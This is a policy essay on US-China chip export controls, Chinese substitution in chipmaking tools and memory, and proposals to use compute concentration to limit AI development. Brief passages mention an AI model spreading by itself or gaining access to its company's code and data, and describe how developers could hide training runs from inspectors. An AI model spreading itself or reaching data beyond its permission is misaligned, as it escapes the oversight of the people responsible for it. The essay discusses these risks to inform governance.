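China has continued to use milder forms of pressure. In August 2026 it tightened licensing of drone parts for the United States and banned dealings with several American organisations, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). It can also delay approvals for mineral exports without announcing a new measure. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare-earth shipments in November were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. American officials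 have complained about the delays, but there is no announced ban for them to negotiate over.

China's leverage will weaken if its customers find other suppliers, which should be easiest for gallium. By Schnebele's estimates, Germany, South Korea and a few other countries have idle or unused capacity for about 100,000 kg a year, more than five times what the United States uses. Some of those plants may be costly to restart, and China has enough spare capacity to undercut them on price. Governments would probably have to guarantee prices or purchases to keep new producers in business.

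Rare earths will take longer. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would have everything it needed within ten months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. The IEA's figures make that implausible for magnets. Outside the main supplier, planned magnet production would match only about a third of the rare earths that mines are expected to produce by 2035. New refineries outside the dominant country cost 20% to over 150% more to build, and about 50% more to run. The IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would require $60 billion of investment over ten years.

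Stockpiles could reduce the danger sooner. The IEA estimates that countries outside the dominant supplier could hold stocks of 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year. These stocks would give companies time to find other suppliers but would not replace lost production in a long dispute.

The Nexperia case shows how quickly this kind of leverage can fade when the product is simple. China's export stop hurt carmakers within weeks, but it also led Nexperia's head office to rely more on plants elsewhere, so a second stop would probably do less damage. Magnet production is harder to replace because China also controls much of the equipment and expertise. For example, only one company outside China makes the equipment for an important process that improves magnets' performance.

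For the next few years, the threat of retaliation will probably deter the broadest American measures, such as the Affiliates Rule, more effectively than narrower ones. It may have less influence on Congress than on a president who wants to preserve a truce. If Trump signed the defence package with the chip bills in late December, Beijing would have only weeks to respond before its suspensions expired on 10 and 27 January.

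## Do export controls speed up the building of substitutes?

Chinese chipmakers are looking for tools and chips from outside the United States, and CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that export controls are speeding up China's search. American companies are likewise looking for minerals from outside China.

The argument that export controls speed up substitution starts with Chinese buyers. Beijing pressed them for decades to buy Chinese chips, but most preferred foreign ones because they worked better. Once a foreign supplier may be cut off, the inferior Chinese product becomes the safer choice. New orders give local suppliers money and a chance to find and fix their products' faults in working fabs. On this view, controls cause delay at first, but the foreign government loses its leverage once the Chinese products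 are good enough.

Fear of being cut off can be enough to speed up work on substitutes. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time on removing American products in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to the company.

The main reply to this argument, made in the same paper, is that China was already trying to replace its foreign suppliers. A 2006 Chinese plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and a roadmap published in 2015 set targets that included domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China also came to dominate solar cell production even though the United States did not restrict the equipment for making the cells. If China would build substitutes anyway, controls sacrifice little leverage and should be judged by how long they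 hold China back.

Suppose China would have made competitive lithography machines by 2036 without controls. If controls brought that date forward to 2030, the allies would lose six years of leverage in return for the harm the controls did to China before then. If controls brought it forward only to 2035, the allies would lose one year.

### Chinese toolmakers

The broker Bernstein, quoted by Hindustan Times in December 2026, estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

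Some reports give a higher figure of 35% for 2025. A Korean newspaper article, 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, explains that this is the share of tools installed, and that the share by sales value was about 23%. The share by value is the better guide to how much revenue foreign companies have lost.

The timing fits the critics' argument, but controls were not the only cause. New Chinese fabs must buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, and the government subsidises such purchases by up to 15%, according to VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn*. Buyers have also turned to Chinese suppliers because of a worldwide equipment shortage. The causes are hard to separate because Beijing may have adopted some of its policies in response to the controls.

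China's progress varies greatly by type of chipmaking tool. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts China's share of the world market in 2025 at 10.2% for etching and cleaning tools and 9.8% for deposition tools, but only 0.2% for lithography. Its share of deposition tools rose by 2.4 percentage points in a year, but its share fell in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging tools.

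A protected market has generally not improved the toolmakers' margins. Hsiao (2026), *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, covers ten listed Chinese companies. Nine of them increased their revenue by 14–49% in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their gross margins. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* attributes the pressure on margins to Chinese suppliers undercutting one another. The toolmakers can probably survive this price competition while the state supports them.

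### Lithography

Chinese fabs prepared for tighter controls by buying foreign machines. China accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. Hindustan Times reported an estimate that Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

This stockpile reduces the delay that later controls can cause. It also complicates the claim that controls guarantee local rivals a market, because Chinese customers who expected controls first spent heavily on ASML's tools. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive said Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" the tools they had bought.

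Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, began producing immersion DUV machines in 2026. Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* cites a Reuters report that the company planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five with ASML's 130. At 20 a year, the company would need 17 years to make as many machines as Chinese fabs already have.

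A new scanner also takes a long time to become useful. No chipmaker had confirmed using Aishengna's machines in production, and Soha says fitting a completely new scanner into a production line usually takes at least two years. Shim Dae-yong, a former SK Hynix executive, told The Korea Herald that initial yields on advanced chips could be only 10–20% (*China's homegrown DUV jolts chip industry, but yield test looms*). Mass production generally needs at least 70%.

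South Korea's industry minister called the machine "shocking and faster than expected". But China's 2015 roadmap, written before the modern controls, called for domestic production before 2025. The controls therefore did not put China ahead of its original schedule, although that schedule may have been unrealistic.

China is much further from making EUV machines. Former ASML engineers helped build a prototype with parts from older ASML systems. It could generate EUV light but had not made working chips by December 2025, according to a Reuters report summarised by TrendForce. The government wanted it to make chips by 2028, but the report's sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

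In autumn 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with a stated output of just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that some early ASML machines had sources of 125–150 watts, still far too little for high-volume production. Langdao seems to measure its light at the source, before any is lost on the way to the wafer, so the real gap is probably wider. The investment bank UBS expects China to mass-produce immersion DUV machines within two to five years but considers EUV machines unrealistic for the next decade.

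### What low yields cost

Without EUV machines, SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors by exposing wafers repeatedly on DUV machines. Industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times think about 40% of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80%.

Suppose a processed wafer costs $10,000 and holds 60 chips:

$10,000 ÷ (60 × 0.80) ≈ $208 for each good chip

$10,000 ÷ (60 × 0.40) ≈ $417 for each good chip

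At the same wafer cost, halving the yield doubles the cost of a working chip. SMIC's disadvantage is probably larger, because the extra exposures also make each wafer more expensive. The finished accelerator would not cost twice as much, since its price also covers memory and packaging.

A government that considers AI chips vital can pay the extra cost of low yields, but it cannot as easily make up for the lost output. At 40% yield, a fab must process twice as many wafers as at 80% to make the same number of good chips, which uses scarce scanner time. Huawei has moved to smaller dies, probably because they have higher yields. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the older 910C had two of about 665.

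SMIC may also be near the limit of what its machines can print. Its leading process fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead until 2030.

### Huawei's chips and Chinese memory

Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in The Decoder. Epoch AI puts its production at 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. That is rapid growth, but much of it has depended on foreign parts. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, as well as South Korean high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how many chips still depend on foreign memory:

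| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips use foreign memory, and only 16% use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the old stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei will then need more memory from CXMT and the smaller Chinese company XMC, or from smugglers.

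CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects the capacity it devotes to HBM to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Using these forecasts, Epoch AI compared what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone with Nvidia's total output. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to nine times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia's overall lead:

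2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese companies could therefore replace a great deal of foreign memory while Huawei remained far behind. The forecast depends on Nvidia keeping to its schedule and on CXMT's yields, but Epoch AI finds a more than 20-fold gap even at the extremes of its estimates.

A shortage of memory already appears to be holding Huawei back. Elonce's *Fabricantes chinos aumentaron hasta 50% el precio de los chips* reports that Huawei raised the price of its 950DT chip by 20–50% within two months in 2026, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), because high-bandwidth memory was scarce and expensive. Epoch AI had assumed a price of around $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing power per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 offers about six times as much.

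### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that the United States should want Chinese developers to use American chips. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and switching takes a lot of work. If Chinese developers move to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, they will expose its faults and help Huawei improve it. Huang fears that AI models around the world could eventually run best on non-American chips.

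The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its V4 model in April 2026 gave this argument some support. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to the model. But sources cited in ServerNews' *На фоне торговой войны США и Китая Huawei прогнозирует рост выручки* say that DeepSeek did most of V4's training on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia when it could not finish, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

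The decision to allow H200 sales partly tested whether new supply would make China dependent on American chips again. In February 2026, Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China’s local production push* predicted that the sales would not slow China's pursuit of self-sufficiency. Beijing then kept most of the chips out, and American companies cannot make China dependent on chips its government blocks. Supporters of sales can reply that years of controls led Beijing to refuse the chips, but dropping the controls now would not restore the trust that existed before.

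Selling chips also has a drawback for a government trying to limit Chinese AI. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. They would help Chinese developers at once, but might take little business from Huawei because it already has more orders than it can fill.

The gap between the best Chinese and American AI models is a poor measure of whether substitution is working. Chinese developers also use imported, rented and diverted chips, so a strong Chinese model may owe little to Chinese hardware. Better methods can also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used software to compensate for the slower connections of its H800s. Published research, skilled staff and the timing of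 releases affect the comparison too. A chip shortage might limit how many experiments a company can run, or how many customers it can serve, before it affects the quality of the company's best model.

### What would have happened without controls?

Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without controls, so simple before-and-after comparisons prove little. CSIS notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 after the United States imposed its controls, but these began in October and cannot explain most of that year's decline. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew quickly after 2022, but it was already growing quickly before then.

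*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for a better comparison in an older American rule. In 2006 the United States proposed restricting sales to China of 77 categories of products with military uses, but it dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. The paper uses data up to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

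Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5%, and imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost American supply. The affected firms increased their research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the restricted products, although from a very low base. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4%.

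This is the strongest evidence for the critics, but it does not show that Chinese firms built good substitutes. A firm can patent a design without building a working machine, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the firms achieved lasting technical progress. The effect on research spending also lost statistical significance when the researchers matched similar firms more closely. The US government chose which products to drop partly by asking whether other countries sold them, so the two groups of importers may have differed from the start.

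*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses financial data from 2012 to 2024 to study companies on the Entity List. On average, listing reduced a company's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%, but did not significantly affect its solvency. These figures may overstate the decline, because the data do not show whether companies moved business to new, unlisted affiliates.

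The two studies are compatible, since a company can sell less and still spend more on research. Neither study measures how many years a control delays or advances a technology, so analysts still have to rely on technical forecasts such as Epoch AI's to estimate that.

### Removing American parts

Substitution also happens outside China. A foreign toolmaker that wants to keep its Chinese customers has a reason to replace American parts, because doing so may free its products from US licence requirements. Industry sources told CSIS that some Chinese customers required American and foreign toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and to remove all US citizens from their supply chains. A Japanese executive said his company would develop separate supply chains for the American and Chinese blocs.

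Chinese buyers are also replacing whole American tools. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China would have grown much faster if Chinese chipmakers had not been designing out American equipment. Albertson and colleagues cite research by Crosignani and others, which found that affected Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese and other non-American ones.

Under the foreign direct product rule, a single chip can bring a tool under US control, so a toolmaker gains little by replacing only some of its American components. But a wider rule gives foreign companies more reason to remove everything it covers. This would probably take ASML the longest, because its light source is American.

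### Lost sales and research budgets

Chinese customers help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had about $19 billion in revenue from China in their 2025 financial years. China's share of revenue fell from 37% to 30% at Applied, from 42% to 34% at Lam and from 43% to 33% at KLA, according to Tom's Hardware. Applied's finance chief said that US restrictions had closed off the equivalent of more than 20% of the Chinese market that year, over twice as much as the year before.

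There is little evidence so far that export controls have reduced innovation. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no effect. The study covered thirty firms, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). But it appeared in 2024, when American toolmakers' sales in China were still growing and few research projects begun under the controls could have produced results.

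Companies can also replace some of the lost revenue. ASML's Roger Dassen told analysts in 2024 that the company bases its forecasts on world demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them. If a Chinese fab cannot buy a machine for advanced chips, a fab in Taiwan or the United States may need it to meet the same demand. That is more likely during the current shortage of tools than in a weak market.

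A complete break with China would be much more expensive. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would gain a combined $62 billion or so, and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. Long uses these estimates to argue for fewer controls. They also suggest that allied competitors would take most of the lost American sales, at least at first. This is one reason the sponsors of the MATCH Act want allies to adopt the same limits.

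### Chips, equipment and servicing

Controls on finished chips give Huawei a large protected market, but Huawei cannot serve it without enough memory and lithography machines. So far, much of the extra demand has raised Huawei's prices. The case for restricting chips therefore depends heavily on the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. If China could buy as much of both as it wanted, the same chip restrictions would help Huawei grow much faster.

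For equipment, the answer depends on the tool. Further restrictions on etching and deposition tools would bring only a short delay, while controls on lithography probably bring several years of delay for each year of leverage lost. These are judgements based on the state of the technology, since no study has measured the delay or the loss of leverage.

Servicing controls could have the fastest effect, because they would apply to the DUV machines that Chinese fabs have already stockpiled. They could also slow Chinese learning. Foreign toolmakers train their customers' staff, and before October 2022 some did contract research on advanced processes for Chinese chipmakers, according to CSIS.

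But a ban could also pass knowledge to a Chinese rival. A lithography veteran who writes under the name Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that Shanghai Aishengna would probably take over the machines if ASML stopped servicing them. It could hire ASML's local staff, take some of the machines apart and collect their data. China's EUV prototype makes this warning more plausible, since former ASML engineers built it from ASML parts. Still, a fab would lose production from every scanner it gave up for study, and copying a machine is much harder than repairing one.

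How governments introduce controls also matters. CSIS argues that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits, because the threat alone makes Chinese companies look for substitutes. The DUV stockpile supports this view. A government that announces restrictions years before enforcing them gives its target both a reason to replace foreign tools and time to buy more of them.

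## Could chip and data-centre concentration support limits on AI development?

Governments have so far used their leverage over chip supplies mainly against rival countries. Some AI safety researchers want governments to use it to limit how powerful an AI system anyone, including domestic companies, may build. These researchers fear that developers will lose control of future systems, or that criminals and hostile states will use them to cause great harm.

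The argument that computing power suits this purpose comes largely from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare it with the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, and give four reasons for preferring it:

- **It is detectable.** Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
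- **It is excludable.** A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, while anyone can copy a published method.
- **It is countable.** An inspector can count chips, and each type has a known speed.
- **It comes from a narrow supply chain.** A government can follow new chips from a handful of factories.

Governments could use these properties to see who is building large models, to steer chips towards useful projects and to enforce safety rules.

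Sastry and colleagues also explain that regulating how people use a finished model isn't enough, because a thief can copy the model and run it on little hardware. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government that waits until a dangerous model exists therefore has far more machines to watch.

### Barnett's plan

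Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting work on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. His plan builds on a draft treaty he wrote with colleagues there, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

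The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover training models that are already far behind the best. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. People could keep using existing models.

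Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored data centre. At half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

An unmonitored owner could therefore train a small model but would need a very long time to train one that broke the ban. The limit is much stricter than the current American rule on rented computing power, which lets Chinese companies use up to 757 H100s at one site without a licence, about 47 times as many.

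Inspectors would also follow new chips from the memory and processor factories through packaging and server assembly to the data centre. Treaty members could normally sell one another chips, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because chips go out of date within a few years, while a country that left could keep making chips in its factories for much longer.

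Barnett keeps the main elements of this plan and lists 15 developments that could make it unworkable. The table groups these developments by how easily he thinks governments could reverse them.

| Area | Development | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Existing chips or new production become too hard to track | With difficulty |
| Chips | Owners defeat the monitoring | Yes |
| Training limits | Better algorithms, or new kinds of AI that need far less computing power | Almost impossible |
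| Training limits | Training spreads over many sites, or limits on research fail | With difficulty |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains or releases one, or one starts to spread by itself | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or world politics changes | With difficulty |
| Politics | Companies gain influence, states refuse inspection, or enforcement is weak | Yes |

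Developing a dangerous model is hard to reverse because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. A leading model fits in about a terabyte of storage, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines.

The plan assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that it was not obvious these models could do much to advance superintelligence. But Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. If he is right, limiting training may no longer be enough. Governments might also have to monitor what existing models are doing, which Barnett considers much harder.

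Barnett recommends some cheaper steps that would keep open the option of limiting AI development without restricting anyone's training yet. Governments would locate existing chips, require location checks in new ones and encourage small customers to rent chips instead of buying them. They would also keep the supply chain concentrated by allowing chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept inspections.

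This last step makes more sense for lithography machines, which China is still years from replacing, than for etching tools. A ban on etching tools could help create the separate supply chain that Barnett wants to prevent.

### A pause button inside the chip

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that depends more on the hardware itself. Some chips would contain a tamper-proof counter that stops them after a set number of operations. Others would need a renewable licence to keep working, or could exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of chips. A global chip registry, export controls and production quotas would support these technical limits.

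Built-in limits could reduce the need for foreign inspectors in sensitive buildings, but chips with secure counters do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Scher and colleagues' plan could start with inspectors, cameras and power measurements, which are available now. It is therefore more practical if governments need to act soon, although they would have to accept more intrusion.

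### Which governments would have to join?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A halt by the United States and China alone might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. The draft treaty therefore starts with these two countries but aims for nearly all other countries to join.

Limits on AI development would need the cooperation of some other countries from the start because of their role in the supply chain. Inspectors would need access to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and to memory plants in South Korea, whose companies make more than four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory. The Netherlands and Japan would have to control new lithography machines. Countries with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, would also have to admit inspectors.

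Taiwan is a special case because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement for chip factories would require Beijing to tolerate it.

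Export controls can make an agreement to limit AI development easier by keeping chips out of many countries. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that this reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Recent American chip sales to the Gulf have the opposite effect, because inspectors would need the consent of each new host government.

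China's participation in any agreement matters most, because China has its own chip industry and probably a large stock of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of that stock is 660,000 H100-equivalents, several times what a very large training run needs. Chinese police could search for these chips if Beijing joined, but foreign inspectors could do little without its cooperation.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to use the threat of throttling trade to get a mutual deal. But China can make threats too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, names export controls on rare earths as one way Beijing could retaliate and adds that the American AI boom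 relies on many Chinese data-centre components.

Keeping a lead over China also conflicts with agreeing on shared limits. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments where possible, but also to withhold advanced chips from China and keep their lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV. A large lead might give China a reason to negotiate, but it would also give China a reason to reject any limit that froze the gap. President Trump attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown, so for now even the American government is not seeking a deal on shared limits.

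### What happens as training becomes more efficient?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today. If the type of chip and the length of the run stay the same, the number needed after three years is:

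Threefold a year: 100,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 3,700 chips

Tenfold a year: 100,000 ÷ 10³ = 100 chips

The table extends the calculation to the highest estimate and to the size of cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,333 | 11,111 | 3,704 | 8 years |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 3.8 years |
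| 60 times | 1,667 | 28 | Less than 1 | 2.1 years |

Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Inspectors could probably keep up with threefold gains for several years, but their ability to keep up with tenfold gains would be in doubt after two years.

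One response is to keep lowering the limits. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models regularly and lowering the limit when a model reaches a given level of ability with less computation than before. But each reduction affects more universities and businesses that have no dangerous plans, and increases the number of places to inspect.

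Barnett and Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it.

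Controlling ideas as well as chips would slow the problem if it worked. But Sastry and colleagues chose chips because ideas are easy to copy and hard to monitor. A plan that has to control both loses much of the advantage of targeting chips, particularly if AI systems can do the research themselves.

Efficiency gains do the most damage to a plan to stop anyone from building AI above a fixed level of capability. They matter less to a government with a more modest aim, such as slowing the companies at the frontier. Those companies use the better methods too, so the most capable models will probably still come from the largest clusters.

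### Training spread over many sites

The chips in a training run normally exchange data constantly, so developers keep them close together. Newer methods let distant sites train a model together while sharing results only occasionally. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes. These models were small, and it is unclear whether the methods can scale up fast enough to train frontier models.

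Splitting a large run among small sites would not make it legal under the draft treaty, which counts chips working together as one cluster. The difficulty would be finding them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hidden run with 100,000 chips would need:

100,000 ÷ 16 = 6,250 sites

6,250 × $500,000 ≈ $3.1 billion

A government could afford that, but it would struggle to keep thousands of sites secret. If efficiency tripled each year for three years, the same model would need only 232 sites and about $116 million. If it rose tenfold each year, the model would need seven sites and $3.5 million. These figures leave out the losses from slow connections, but they still show that training spread across many sites threatens the plan much more when efficiency is also improving.

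A developer could also divide its work among cloud companies. Ansari describes an analysis by the research organisation RAND in which someone disguises a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations as 58 runs of 10²² each. A cloud company that saw only its own part would have little reason to suspect anything, so the companies would have to share customer records to detect the larger run.

Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to train large models on them. Governments could also reduce the permitted size of these clusters, ask internet providers to look for unusual traffic, or use their intelligence agencies. Barnett concedes that skilled opponents might disguise the traffic.

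Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) accept in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that spreading training across sites makes runs harder to detect and shut down, but maintain that export controls remain relevant. Their argument is a good one for new chips, because a run over many sites needs at least as many chips as a run in one building, and those chips still come from the same few factories. Tracking production therefore becomes more important as data centres become harder to spot, although it does not help with chips that governments have already lost track of.

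### Who would hold the power?

The same controls could put a great deal of power in very few hands. Sastry and colleagues list this danger themselves. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. The treaty would also allow equipment that let the council switch off chips remotely. A country such as India or Brazil would then depend on two foreign governments for permission to train a large model at home. Ansari expects many states to find a remote off-switch unacceptable.

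Some companies would gain as well. Five American companies already own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Barnett's advice to rent chips to small customers instead of selling them would probably increase large operators' share. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training could reduce harmful concentrations of power, even though it makes monitoring harder.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects such a system soon. To someone who doubts it, the limits would give two governments new powers to prevent a danger that may never arise.

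Other safeguards do not depend on that forecast. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, review the controls regularly and protect users' privacy. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how rival blocs could check each other's work. Each bloc would supply its own security processor, and a device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Representatives of both blocs would watch production, and an international body would test a random sample of finished devices. If it tested one in every 1,000, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices would be:

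1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Such checks could stop one bloc from cheating the other. They offer less to countries outside both blocs, which would have to trust the two not to act together against them.

Concentration also leaves every country exposed to a war over Taiwan, which could stop most of the supply of new leading-edge chips because TSMC still makes most of them on the island. That would slow the growth of AI but be a poor substitute for an agreed limit. Developers could keep training models in existing data centres, and Barnett warns that fighting between the United States and China would make negotiations impossible and might push both to develop more powerful AI for military advantage.

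The supply chain could become safer from war without becoming much harder to monitor. Inspectors need the number of advanced fabs to stay small, but the fabs don't all have to be in one place. If TSMC made more of its best chips in Arizona and Japan, inspectors would have a few more sites to visit, in countries that might well accept inspections. This would fit Barnett's advice about which countries get the equipment.

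### Could a developer escape by moving?

An AI developer can move its staff to another country within months, but it also needs chips. Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members, and any chips the developer rented in a member country would still be monitored. To escape the treaty's limits, the developer would have to find a non-member that already had a large stock of chips, and those chips would soon become outdated.

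A limit in only one country would be much easier to avoid. A developer could keep its offices at home and train its models in a foreign data centre, unless its home government also regulated what its companies did abroad. Researchers could also move and take their ideas with them. Barnett warns that limits on research would fail if enough researchers went to countries that refused to cooperate.

Some existing laws avoid this problem by applying to companies that want customers in a particular market. The European Union's AI Act covers anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they trained it. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers developers based on the size of their training runs, wherever these take place. In practice, California can enforce it against companies that do business there.

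| Rule | Operations in training | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents; more for large companies |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that proposed treaties generally set lower thresholds than existing laws. The two laws also impose much lighter duties on developers above the threshold, who may train a model of any size if they meet those duties.

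Rules tied to a market do not need a chokepoint, so they would still work if every country could make its own chips, as long as developers wanted European or Californian customers. But they give a government little power over a model that a foreign company trains and uses only internally. Sastry and colleagues warn that such a model could be dangerous, for example if it gained access to the company's code and data.

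A company could also train a large model that it never sells and use it to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model might fall below the legal threshold while keeping much of the larger one's ability. Inspectors at the data centre could notice the larger model's training run, which a regulator who looked only at products might miss. According to Ansari, the EU also relies on developers to report how much computation they used and has no independent technical means of checking.

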